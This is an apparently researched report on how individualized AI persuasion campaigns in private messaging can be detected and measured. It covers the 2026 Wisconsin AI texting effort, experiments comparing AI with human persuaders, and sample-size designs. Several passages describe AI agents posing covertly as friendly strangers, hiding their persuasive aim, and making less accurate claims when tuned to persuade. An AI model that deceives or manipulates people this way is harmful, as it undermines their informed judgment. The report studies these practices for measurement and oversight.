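# Measuring individualized AI persuasion campaigns in private channels

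## What private AI persuasion is and what there is to measure

An individualized AI persuasion campaign is an organized effort to change what many people think or do, in which an AI agent writes different messages for each person. The agent is a program built on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and it can hold thousands of conversations at once. These conversations can take place in private channels, such as text messages, messaging apps, direct messages, email, calls and chatbot sessions, where only the participants and sometimes the service provider have access to the content. Researchers can record television advertisements and collect public posts, but they can't collect private conversations in the same way. This makes it hard to find out whether a campaign is under way, how many people it has contacted and whether it has changed any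 minds.

American campaigns took up texting in earnest in 2020, when they were struggling to reach voters by other means, according to a texting executive in NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (July 2026). They now send billions of texts in each election cycle, but answering the replies is harder than sending the texts. In Campaigns & Elections' *Political SMS Solved Scale. But Not Replies*, Thomas Carroll, who runs the AI texting company Convos, says a few staff members can handle the early answers, but then hundreds become thousands and the queue grows faster than people can clear it. An AI agent can answer replies as they arrive, which has made two-way persuasion by text cheap enough to try on a whole state.

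### The definition and four cases

An individualized campaign is an organized effort to persuade in which an AI writes one side of a dialogue and what it writes differs from one recipient to the next.

A mass text with the recipient's name inserted has the purpose but not the other two features. Software fills a blank in a template, so a researcher who has one copy in effect has them all. Using AI does not by itself change this. In 2024, New Hampshire residents received robocalls in an AI imitation of President Biden's voice, telling them to skip the Democratic primary. The calls played a recording, so recipients could not have a conversation with it.

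An AI agent that answers voters' replies is the clearest case that qualifies as private AI persuasion. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* explains how Convos does this. The client supplies candidate biographies, policies and event details, the system sends out "starter texts", and the agent takes over when somebody writes back. Carroll distinguishes his product from general chatbots because it draws only on the client's material. That restriction limits what the agent can say, but two voters who ask different questions still get different answers. Some campaigns use such agents mainly to record what voters care about, and an agent that only collects answers is closer to a poll than to persuasion. The Republican strategist Eric Wilson told NPR that a human writes the first text in almost all cases. A voter who never replies has therefore usually received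 an ordinary mass text rather than an individualized message.

Suppose an account on a messaging app poses as a friendly stranger, chats for weeks about football and children, and then gradually turns the conversation to an election. If one organization uses AI to run hundreds of these accounts, the campaign has all three features of the definition. Deception about identity makes the campaign worse, but the definition does not require it. The deception also makes the campaign harder to measure, because the recipient, who has the whole conversation, may not know that anybody is trying to persuade them. A person who uses AI to charm one acquaintance falls outside the definition because the effort is not aimed at many people.

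A shopping assistant that favours a sponsor is the hardest of the four cases to classify. The customer starts the conversation, the AI tailors every answer, and whether this is a campaign depends on why the assistant favours the sponsor. It is a campaign, with a commercial aim instead of a political one, if the company instructed the assistant to steer people towards a paying brand, but not if the favouritism is an accident of training. A political consultant quoted by Deseret News in May 2026 gave an example of unintended favouritism. In 2024, ChatGPT recommended a candidate to him based on an endorsement by Donald Trump that did not exist. A customer could not tell such an error from an instruction by reading the assistant's answers, because the evidence of purpose is in the company's instructions and contracts.

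### Open and covert, and invisible either way

In open campaigning, the sponsor admits to the effort and its aim, while in covert influence the sponsor hides at least one of them. Both political campaigns and covert influence operations now reportedly use AI for two-way text conversations with the public, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026).

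Persuasion campaigns that tell recipients they are using AI also need detecting, because they may still be invisible to everyone else. An agent can introduce itself as an AI in its first message, as some states now require, and leave nothing that a researcher, a journalist or the opposing candidate could find. Companies that sell AI texting told NPR that their clients were reluctant to go public, partly to protect their methods and partly because they did not know how voters would react. NPR found it difficult to establish how many campaigns were using the technology.

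### What happened in 2026

The best-documented deployment was in Wisconsin, before the state's April 2026 Supreme Court election. Defend Our Courts, an outside group backing the liberal candidate Chris Taylor, hired Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. A message quoted in WPR's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) invited questions about Taylor's record and continued, "I'm a virtual assistant standing by to answer your questions". Taylor's campaign said it could not control what outside groups did.

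The published figures differ. Defend Our Courts told WPR that more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 responded. This count of people who replied is the closest to a primary figure. Deseret News reports "more than 10,000 conversations" in less than three weeks, which is probably the same count. Other accounts report about 1.17 million voters, a cost of about $84,000 and 21,316 conversations, none of which appears in what the group told WPR. The two conversation counts could both be right, because 21,316 is also "over 10,000", and a tally that includes one-word answers, or counts people again when they return days later, will be higher than a stricter one. Without a definition from the group or from Convos, it is sensible to give the response rate as a range of about 0.9% to 1.8% of the people texted.

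The $84,000 operation cost roughly seven cents per voter texted and about four to eight dollars per conversation. WisPolitics' *Taylor outspends Lazar 15-1 in court race* (2026) reports that Taylor and her allies had spent more than $5.6 million by late March, so the AI texting would have come to about 1.5% of that sum. A program that contacted over a million people could therefore be easy to miss in the campaign's accounts.

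Vendors report higher response rates elsewhere. NPR reports that 5–10% of people respond to texts from the firm Vector Political, and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. This means 0.5–2% of the people texted have a long exchange, which is about the share that replied at all in Wisconsin. But the firm also said it sent two and a half million texts in the year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred texts. Both statements can be true if each person received five to ten texts, or if the firm doesn't count every reply as a conversation. Rates per person and per text are easy to confuse, and here they differ by up to tenfold.

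Figures from a different vendor show another way a reply rate can mislead. In June 2026 the texting company Subtext announced a product for campaigns, built with the AI firm aKillion, and described a program of nearly 71,000 texts with a 2% response rate. It said that nearly 14% of "those who engaged" became donors, giving 115 contributions in total. But 2% of 71,000 is about 1,400 people, and 14% of those would be nearly 200 donors. The figures fit if only about 800 people counted as engaged. The other 600 or so may have been people opting out, which would match Subtext's reported opt-out rate of under 1%. If so, a large share of the responses were requests to stop the texts.

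Campaigns' use of AI text conversations was growing quickly by the autumn of 2026. Convos worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and aimed for more than a hundred in 2026. By July it was about halfway to that target. In late October, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* described a growing number of midterm campaigns experimenting with these conversations, including that of Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat who calls himself "personally pretty against AI".

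### Who holds the traces

A public trace is anything a campaign leaves that an outsider can observe without help from a participant or a company. Many individualized campaigns leave few or no public traces, but they still leave records in four places.

The recipient has the complete text of one conversation, along with the sender's number or account and the time of each message. This is the only copy of the content that an ordinary person can freely hand over. But it is a very small part of the campaign, and people delete messages.

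The messaging service or phone carrier sees far more people but often much less of what they send each other. Carriers can read ordinary text messages (SMS) that pass through their networks. American carriers also require businesses and campaigns that send bulk texts from normal ten-digit numbers to register under a scheme called 10DLC, and Carroll notes that this brings scrutiny of traffic patterns and the handling of opt-outs. The industry therefore has a name on file for senders who comply, while for those who get around registration it can see the traffic pattern but has no name to attach to it.

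Messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Signal use end-to-end encryption. The sender's device scrambles each message with keys that exist only on the devices in the conversation, and the recipient's device restores it, so the company that relays it cannot read its text or see its pictures. The company can generally still see metadata, meaning which account contacted which, when, how often and roughly how much data passed, because it has to deliver the messages. This matters a good deal outside the United States. Hackenburg and colleagues point to India and Brazil as countries where political campaigns use messaging apps heavily.

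Encryption hides the content of a conversation from anyone between the two ends. The AI agent is one of those ends, so whoever operates it can read every message. The AI developer often can too. When the agent uses a commercial model over the internet, it must send the conversation in readable form so that the model can reply. The developer then holds the campaign's instructions, the voter's messages and the replies, though not necessarily the voter's name or number. If the campaign instead runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own machines, the developer receives none of this.

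That leaves the campaign and its vendors, who have nearly everything: the list of people contacted, the instructions to the agent, all the conversations, and usually a good deal of other information about each voter. Subtext advertises that its system captures every exchange and adds it to the individual voter file, the database in which a campaign keeps what it knows about each voter. Convos gives its clients reports on which questions and frustrations come up most. The campaign and its vendors therefore have the most complete record and the least reason to share it. The law does require some disclosure. WisPolitics reported that another liberal group in the Wisconsin race, A Better Wisconsin Together Political Fund, filed reports with the state's Ethics Commission on $238,889 of spending for digital advertisements, including $5,850 in staff time. Such filings are a useful public record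 of spending, but they would not show what an agent wrote to voters.

### Presence, reach, attribution and effect

In October 2024, young people in Wisconsin received anonymous texts warning that anyone who voted illegally could go to prison. WPR's *Voting rights groups request investigation into ‘intimidating’ texts* showed a screenshot from a recipient. There is no sign that AI was involved, but the case is useful for separating four quantities that people tend to treat as one when they discuss hidden persuasion.

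The screenshot established presence, meaning that a campaign existed, but not reach, meaning how many people received the texts. The Daily Cardinal's *Young Wisconsin voters targeted in texting scam* (2024) reported only an "unknown number" of recipients. Attribution was also unresolved, so voting-rights groups asked the state and federal justice departments to investigate who was behind the texts. Nor can a screenshot show persuasive effect, which here means whether the warnings kept anyone from voting.

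Even showing that a campaign exists is harder when its messages are individualized. One screenshot proves only that one conversation took place. Two screenshots from the same campaign may not share a sentence unless both include the starter text, so the text matching that exposes a mass mailing can fail.

A figure for reach needs to specify whether it counts people contacted or people who conversed. In Wisconsin, the campaign contacted over 1.1 million people and conversed with perhaps 1–2% of them, and either number could accurately be reported as its reach. Even the number contacted can overstate how many people read a message, since a delivered text may go unread and Apple has begun to filter solicitations out of the main inbox.

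Attribution has several layers: the vendor using a phone number, the vendor's client, and the client's donors. An investigator can identify one correctly and miss the one that matters. Before Wisconsin's 2025 court election, voters received deceptive texts from a group called Building America's Future. The main news in Associated Press' *A group funded by Musk is behind deceptive ads and texts* (2025) was that Elon Musk had backed the group.

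Persuasive effect is the average change in attitude or behaviour that the contact causes, compared with people who did not receive it. Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants chat with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic, and measured persuasion as the difference from that group, which was about 13 percentage points for AI on a 0–100 scale of agreement. The published accounts of the Wisconsin deployment include no such comparison group. Taylor won by a wide margin, but she and her allies had also outspent the other side 15 to 1, so the result cannot show what the texting contributed. A partner at the vendor Vector Political told NPR that some people talk to its agent "for hours", but they may do so out of patience, loneliness or interest in politics, without changing their minds. Comparing people who replied with those who did not would not isolate the effect either, because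 someone willing to text back about a judicial election probably differed from their neighbours before the first message arrived.

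## How far a conversation with an AI changes minds

In an experiment, the researcher decides who has the persuasive conversation, which creates the comparison group that the accounts of the Wisconsin texting lack. Researchers have now run such experiments on more than 100,000 people, nearly all paid volunteers recruited online. One conversation with an AI typically moves attitudes on a policy by around ten points on a 0–100 scale, and attitudes to well-known candidates by less. Most of the change fades within months.

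### The standard experiment

A participant rates their agreement with a statement, for instance that the US minimum wage should rise to $15 an hour, from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigns them to a text conversation with either an AI instructed to argue for a position on the statement or, as a control, an AI that chats about something non-political. Afterwards the participant rates the statement again. The persuasive effect is the average second rating after the persuasive chat minus the average after the control chat, with a difference toward the AI's position counted as positive.

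Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average at the start, so a difference at the end comes from the persuasion. A before-and-after comparison alone would be weaker, because people often answer a little differently the second time whatever happened in between. The first rating is still useful, since where people end up depends mostly on where they began. In simplified form, researchers fit the equation

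second rating = a + b × first rating + e × treated + noise

where "treated" is 1 for people who had the persuasive chat and 0 for the control group, and e is the effect.

An average effect of ten points could mean that everyone moved ten points or that one person in five moved fifty. Some studies instead report the share of people who end up on the AI's side. The two measures give different numbers for the same conversations, so they are not directly comparable.

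### AI against skilled human persuaders

The June 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues is the most demanding test so far of whether AI persuades better than people do. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people. The first three concerned ten UK policy proposals, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers tried hard to find people who might out-persuade the AI, and offered the best of them prizes of up to £1,000.

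| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect compared with neutral chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | Chose the issues; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
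| 19 professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

*Points on a 0–100 scale of agreement, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.*

Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, depending on the group of persuaders. No individual human persuader had a larger estimated effect than the AI.

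Forty-three of the debaters then came back for about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The AI still led by 4.1 points (2.5 to 5.7), down from 6.0 before the coaching. (The 6.0 comes from comparing the debaters only with the AI in their own experiment. The table uses the AI's average over three experiments, which is why it shows 4.6.)

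### Length and speed

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half each. The AI's averaged 294 words and began in under a second. To test how much length and speed mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI limited to about the debaters' reply length and response time. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6).

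The slowed AI, which tied with coached debating champions, still had a large effect. That effect was 4.2 points smaller than the unrestricted AI's but nearly ten points larger than the neutral chat's. The slowed AI's result is probably the better guide to campaigns by text message, where a 294-word reply would look odd. The experiment cut length and speed together, so it can't show which cut reduced the AI's effect more, and a texting agent can still reply quickly. But if short replies bring an AI down to the level of a very good human, a texting campaign that uses one mainly gains the ability to hold thousands of such conversations at once.

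Throughput seems to matter because it lets the AI make more factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75%, and participants mostly couldn't tell when a persuader's claims were false. These are correlations between group averages, and persuaders who make more claims usually also write more. However, the number of claims predicted the effect better than word count did.

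### Instructions, training and choice of model

The link between information and persuasion had already appeared in a larger study in *Science*. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues, varying the model, its training and its instructions. AIs told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for AIs told only to be as persuasive as they could. AIs told to appeal to the participant's moral values moved people less than either group.

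Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Training aimed at persuasion could add more. The researchers built a second model to predict which of a dozen or more draft replies would shift the participant most, and had the AI send that one. This raised a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger commercial model. A campaign that runs its own model, where no developer can see how it is used, can therefore still be persuasive.

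The more persuasive versions also tended to be less accurate. When a newer GPT-4o was told to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But falsehood itself doesn't seem to persuade, since telling one model to make up information made it less accurate without making it more persuasive. The researchers estimate that combining the most effective choices would move people 15.9 points on average, and 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start.

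Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, cast doubt on whether asking a model for facts makes it more persuasive in general. They tested seven models on 19,145 people and two American issues, the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants, and measured the share of people supporting the AI's side. The same kind of instruction gave no overall advantage. It seemed to help Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok, but it cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20 percentage points to 11. Two issues are too few to rule out that facts help on most subjects, but the results show that an instruction that works for one model can fail on another.

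In the later of the two experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the largest average shift, at 19 percentage points, followed by GPT-5 and Gemini 3 at around 15 and Grok 4 at 12. These averages are imprecise, but the models ranked in the same order on both issues. Chen and colleagues also showed some participants a 30–60 second video of a real advocate on the tuition question. The video moved 13.5% of people, compared with 20.3% for the AIs. A chat lasts much longer than an advertisement, so this compares two campaign methods that differ in how much argument people hear. Across both experiments, the researchers report only one conversation in which a model declined to persuade.

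### Candidates and ballot questions

Voters know more about presidential candidates than about most policies, and their views of candidates are harder to change. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reported experiments during election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. Some participants talked to an AI supporting one candidate, and the rest talked to an AI supporting the rival. The main result is the gap between these two groups afterwards, rather than a comparison with people who had a neutral chat.

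Among 2,306 Americans in 2024, that gap was 2.9 points (2.0 to 3.7) on a 0–100 scale running from Kamala Harris to Donald Trump. In Canada and Poland it was about 10 points. Each gap combines the effects of two AIs arguing for opposing sides, so the average effect of a single AI was half as large, about 1.4 points in the United States and 5 in the other two countries. These effects are therefore smaller relative to those in the policy experiments than they first appear. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on the study, nonetheless judged the American shift larger than the average effect of political advertising.

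People without settled views can move much further. Lin and colleagues also ran an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. Of the roughly 500 participants, 193 did not already feel strongly for or against it. Within that group, those who talked to the "yes" AI ended up 22.7 points (17.0 to 28.5) more favourable than those who talked to the "no" AI. Many voters in a state court election like Wisconsin's barely know the candidates, so they may be more like that group than like voters in a presidential race.

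Facts mattered in these experiments too. When the researchers forbade the AI to use them, the gap between the candidates' groups fell from 10 points to about 4 in Canada and about 2 in Poland. Chen and colleagues object that a ban on facts may make a model worse at conversation generally, in which case the drop would overstate how much facts contribute.

### Signing and giving

Campaigns usually want people to act, and a change of opinion may not lead to action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, measured both. They had AI models urge 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition and child poverty. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate page and submitted their name and email address. The conversations took about seven minutes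 and raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most did not collect the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. With so few points to compare, the data would also fit correlations of about 0.5 in the first experiment and 0.8 in the second, so a correlation can't be ruled out. The results for individual strategies are more direct evidence that attitudes and actions respond to different things. Presenting facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst of the eight for collecting signatures, with an effect of 16.2 percentage points. A mixed strategy, in which the AI could draw on emotion,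 planning, commitment and other techniques, had an effect of 23.7 points.

The two effects also appeared in different people. Attitudes changed mainly among participants who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who did. A researcher who tracked only opinions could therefore miss a campaign that was getting its own supporters to act. Asking people how they felt about the conversation would not solve this problem. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews experiments on charity appeals in which an AI's emotional style and apparent personality changed how much people trusted it but did not consistently change how much they gave.

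The last of the four experiments comparing AI with skilled humans measured donations. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and gave each participant a £1 bonus to keep or donate to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6) and the AI by 21.3 pence (16.6 to 26.0), a difference of 14.7 pence (11.3 to 18.1). More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation achieves, so information can prompt action when it is about the action itself. However, canvassers usually work face to face, and typing may have kept them from using some of their skills.

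### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the participants in their experiments. In the three policy experiments, 2,782 people rated the same proposals again, between 5 and 10 months after the conversation. Among the conversations they could follow up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9), which is indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, participants received a new £1 after four and a half months and could choose again, and the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on their choice.

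Earlier studies followed up sooner and found that more of the effect remained. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and Vargiu and Nai report that about a third remained in the American election experiment. The later follow-up found that about 14% remained. The studies used different models and issues, so these figures don't form a single decay curve, but they all suggest that much of the effect fades early.

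The 1.9 points that remained are small, but they help answer the common objection that participants just say what they think the researcher wants to hear. Answers given only to please a researcher would be unlikely to last for months. The decay also limits when anyone can measure a campaign. Contacting voters in the last week before an election can work even if the effect lasts only a few days, but researchers who start their survey the following spring would be trying to detect a couple of points at most.

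### Does personalization help?

An AI can personalize private persuasion in two ways. It can use profile data it has before the conversation begins, such as the person's age, party or past opinions, and it can adapt to what the person says as they talk. Any competent chatbot adapts without being told to, so most experiments on personalization test what profile data adds to a conversation that is already responsive.

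Personalizing the AI's arguments adds little to their persuasiveness, according to the largest study, published in *Science*. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the AI information about participants in three ways. In the simplest, its instructions included the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it. In another, the researchers trained the model on conversations together with the participants' ratings, reasons and nine demographic and political details. In the third, the model that chose between draft replies also had all this information. Personalization increased persuasion by an average of 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64), and no method in any of the experiments added more than one point.

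In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 argue against the existing views of about 3,700 Americans on immigration or schools. Some participants read a generic message, some read one tailored to their characteristics and beliefs, and others had a six-turn conversation with GPT-4. Most versions moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and neither tailoring nor conversation did clearly better than the generic message.

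The best-known contrary result comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. However, a win over humans combines the effect of the information with GPT-4's general skill at arguing. The *Science* experiments compared AIs that had the information with AIs that didn't, over far more conversations, so they are the better guide to the information's value. Demographic details may still help more in some settings, such as a formal debate, than they do on average.

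In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalized charity appeals raised more money than generic ones in the second study but not in the first. Appeals personalized for the wrong type of person consistently did worse than generic ones, so a campaign that tailors messages using an out-of-date voter file could do worse than if it had sent generic ones. The evidence is also limited, as *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that had explicitly used personalization.

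Few experiments isolate the second kind, adapting to what the person says. The closest is one arm of the Polish election experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which the AI received no profile and was instructed not to adjust its arguments or tone to the participant's replies. It could only acknowledge each message briefly before continuing with a general case for its candidate. The gap between the two candidates' groups was 1.6 points smaller than under the normal instructions, but the interval ran from 6.0 points smaller to 2.9 points larger, so adapting could account for more than half of the effect or for none of it.

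Comparing a conversation with a fixed message gives indirect evidence of how much responding to the person matters. In the *Science* study, conversations moved people 41–52% more than a 200-word message from the same model. Some of that may come from responding to the person, but a conversation also lasts longer and can include more claims. Argyle and colleagues did not find such a difference, but their experiment could have missed one. Their effects were so much smaller that a gain of 41–52% would have been only one or two points, and the experiment could not reliably detect differences below about 1.5 points.

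Profile data may be more useful for choosing whom to contact than for choosing what to tell them. The group behind the Wisconsin texts, for instance, targeted voters it had identified as undecided. These experiments assign messages to whoever takes part, so they don't measure what a campaign gains by choosing whom to contact. But they suggest that an AI can be persuasive without a detailed file on each person, so a campaign may not need to buy or steal one.

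### What paid, consenting participants cannot show

These experiments differ from a real campaign most in how much attention people give. Participants had agreed to a paid conversation, whereas in Wisconsin only about 1–2% of people who received a text replied. Payment doesn't fully explain the difference, since participants in the *Science* study could leave after two turns for the same fee but stayed for seven on average. But they had already set aside time for a survey, while a text arrives when people are doing something else. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of getting people to engage may limit AI persuasion more than the choice of technique does.

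People who reply to an unexpected political text also differ from those who sign up for studies. They might be unusually open-minded, in which case the experiments would understate the effect on them. Or they might be firm supporters and angry opponents, whose views an argument hardly changes. A referee in the published *Peer Review File* for the election experiments raised a similar concern: that someone willing to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to new arguments than most voters.

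The studies also differ in what participants know about their conversation partner. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. In the contest with debaters and canvassers, the researchers did not tell people whether they were talking to a human or a machine. In the petition study, the AI was instructed to hide its aim. None of these conditions quite matches a text from a named political group, whose motives the recipient may distrust from the start. An experiment with ChatGPT on economic misconceptions, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, suggests that such distrust makes messages less persuasive. A covert campaign would avoid this effect as long as it went undetected.

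The actions in these studies required little effort or money, since participants only had to give a signature or part of a pound they had just received. None of the studies measured whether anyone voted differently, and the election experiments relied on what people said they would do. Participants also didn't get the rival campaign's texts the same evening, as voters in a contested race might.

The experiments least resemble a campaign in which a friendly stranger chats for weeks before mentioning an election. The conversations with debaters and canvassers stopped at ten turns, and participants had never met the person they were talking to. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages between people who already know each other can be unusually effective, and list repeated conversations as a question for future research. An AI that messages people every few days might renew an effect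 that would otherwise fade, or it might annoy them into blocking the number.

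## From one conversation to the effect of a campaign

The persuasion experiments measure what a conversation does to the person who has it. Most of the people a campaign contacts never have one, so its average effect on them is much smaller. A simple formula connects the two:

average effect on those contacted = share who converse × effect per conversation × share of the effect that lasts

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They follow the political scientist John Zaller, who divided persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it, and object that almost all research on AI persuasion has tested only acceptance.

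### The Wisconsin numbers

The higher of the two conversation counts from Wisconsin is 21,316 among about 1.17 million people texted, or 1.82%. In the policy experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues later followed up, the AI's immediate effect was 12.9 points on a 0–100 scale. If each Wisconsin conversation had that effect, the average over everyone texted would be 0.0182 × 12.9, or about 0.23 points. With the effect found up to ten months later, 1.9 points per conversation, the average would be about 0.03 points. Using the lower conversation count, around 0.9%, would halve both averages.

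This calculation assumes that the first text has no effect on people who ignore it. They make up about 98% of the total, so even a small effect on them would matter. If reading the text moved each of them by a tenth of a point, the campaign's average effect would rise by nearly half, or fall by nearly half if the text annoyed them and moved them the other way.

A test that used advertisements instead of text messages drew a similar share of people into conversation. Chen and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta inviting people to talk to a chatbot about politics, and one version offered them $1 to do so. That version reached 8,253 people and led to 73 conversations (0.9%) in which the person wrote at least two messages. The researchers calculated that showing it to 130 million American adults would yield about 1.1 million such conversations and 57,000 votes, or one vote for roughly every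 2,300 people reached.

### Why the inputs may be wrong

The 12.9-point effect was measured in paid volunteers, who may be easier or harder to persuade than people who answer a campaign's texts. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that their survey participants were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who came through the Meta advertisements, which suggests that 12.9 is too high. But the Wisconsin group had selected undecided voters. Its cofounder told WPR that most residents were still unsure whom to vote for less than two months before the election, and people without settled views can change their minds a lot.

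The effect also depends on the subject. If the policy figure were replaced with the 1.4 points found for the 2024 presidential race, the Wisconsin average would be under 0.03 points on the day of the conversation. The effect for a little-known judge is probably somewhere between the policy and presidential figures.

Campaign chats are also likely to be shorter than the 14 minutes typical of the policy experiments. Short exchanges can still persuade, at least when the person has set aside time for them. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition. It typically wrote only 258 words in the entire conversation, fewer than the AI in the policy experiments wrote in an average reply. Support for the proposal rose by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained a month later.

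Effects measured in surveys are usually smaller outside them. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's effect in a survey experiment would remain if it ran as a YouTube advertisement that viewers couldn't skip. The median answer was 14%, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%. These estimates don't apply directly to chats, because someone who writes back is giving the conversation at least some attention. But the range shows how little the respondents agreed on a number that could change the result by a large factor.

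### How large a holdout experiment has to be

A campaign can avoid guessing at these inputs by keeping a holdout group: people on its list whom it randomly chooses not to text. It then surveys both groups and compares their average attitudes. The number of people it needs in each group is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ²

where δ is the effect to detect and σ is the residual standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers still vary after accounting for what they thought beforehand. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size δ if it exists. With σ at 18 points and δ at 0.235, the unrounded Wisconsin figure, n is about 92,000 per group.

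| Situation | Share who converse | Effect per conversation | Average effect | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, higher count | 1.82% | 12.9 | 0.23 | 92,000 |
| Wisconsin, lower count | 0.9% | 12.9 | 0.12 | 377,000 |
| Higher count, up to ten months later | 1.82% | 1.9 | 0.03 | 4.3 million |
| Higher count, presidential-race effect | 1.82% | 1.4 | 0.03 | 7.8 million |
| One in ten converses | 10% | 12.9 | 1.3 | 3,100 |
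| Only people who reply | 100% | 12.9 | 12.9 | 31 |

*Effects in points on a 0–100 scale. All rows assume a residual standard deviation of 18 points, 80% power and two groups of equal size.*

The 18 points are an assumption, and the required sample is inversely proportional to the square of this number. At 12 points, the sample in the first row would be about 41,000 people per group. The share who converse has the same effect, so halving it quadruples the required sample.

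The numbers in the table are completed surveys. If 2% of the people invited responded, the first row would require inviting about nine million people, more than live in Wisconsin. The campaign could do better by surveying people first and randomizing only those who responded, though people who answer surveys may also be more willing to answer texts.

American states keep records of who voted, so experiments can measure turnout without a survey, which makes very large experiments possible. But the records don't show whom anyone voted for. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) describes one such experiment with online political advertising, which covered two million voters over eight months. The advertisements' effects on turnout were small but distinguishable from zero.

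### Randomizing after the reply

A holdout experiment needs so many people because few of them would ever reply. It is more efficient to text everyone first and randomize only those who reply. The software assigns half of them to the persuasive agent and half to an agent that discusses something neutral, such as how to find a polling place. Because both groups consist entirely of people who replied, comparing them shows the full effect of the conversation.

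If the effect is 12.9 points, this design needs about 31 people per group, or a little over 60 in total. Even if the effect is 1.4 points, it would need only about 2,600 per group, and Wisconsin had more than 10,000 people who replied. The campaign can then multiply the measured effect by its reply rate to get the average effect over everyone it texted. A campaign that doesn't want to give up half its conversations could send only a tenth of them to the neutral agent, but it would then need more people overall.

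The design does not measure the effect of the first text, since both groups received it. It can also overestimate persuasion if the persuasive agent irritates some opponents so much that they ignore the follow-up survey, because the people who remain will look more favourable than the group really is. Researchers should therefore check whether the two groups answer the survey at similar rates.

Only an organization that controls the replies can run this experiment. That means the campaign, its texting company or, for conversations inside a chatbot, the company that operates the chatbot. An outside researcher doesn't know who has replied and can't send those people to a different agent.

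### What outsiders can do

Outsiders can't randomize the campaign's messages, but they can randomize something that changes how many of those messages people see or answer. In an encouragement design, researchers randomly choose some participants and ask or pay them to change their behaviour. They then estimate the effect of a conversation as

difference in average attitudes ÷ difference in the share who conversed

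This works only if the encouragement affects attitudes solely through the conversations. The estimate applies only to people whose behaviour the encouragement changed.

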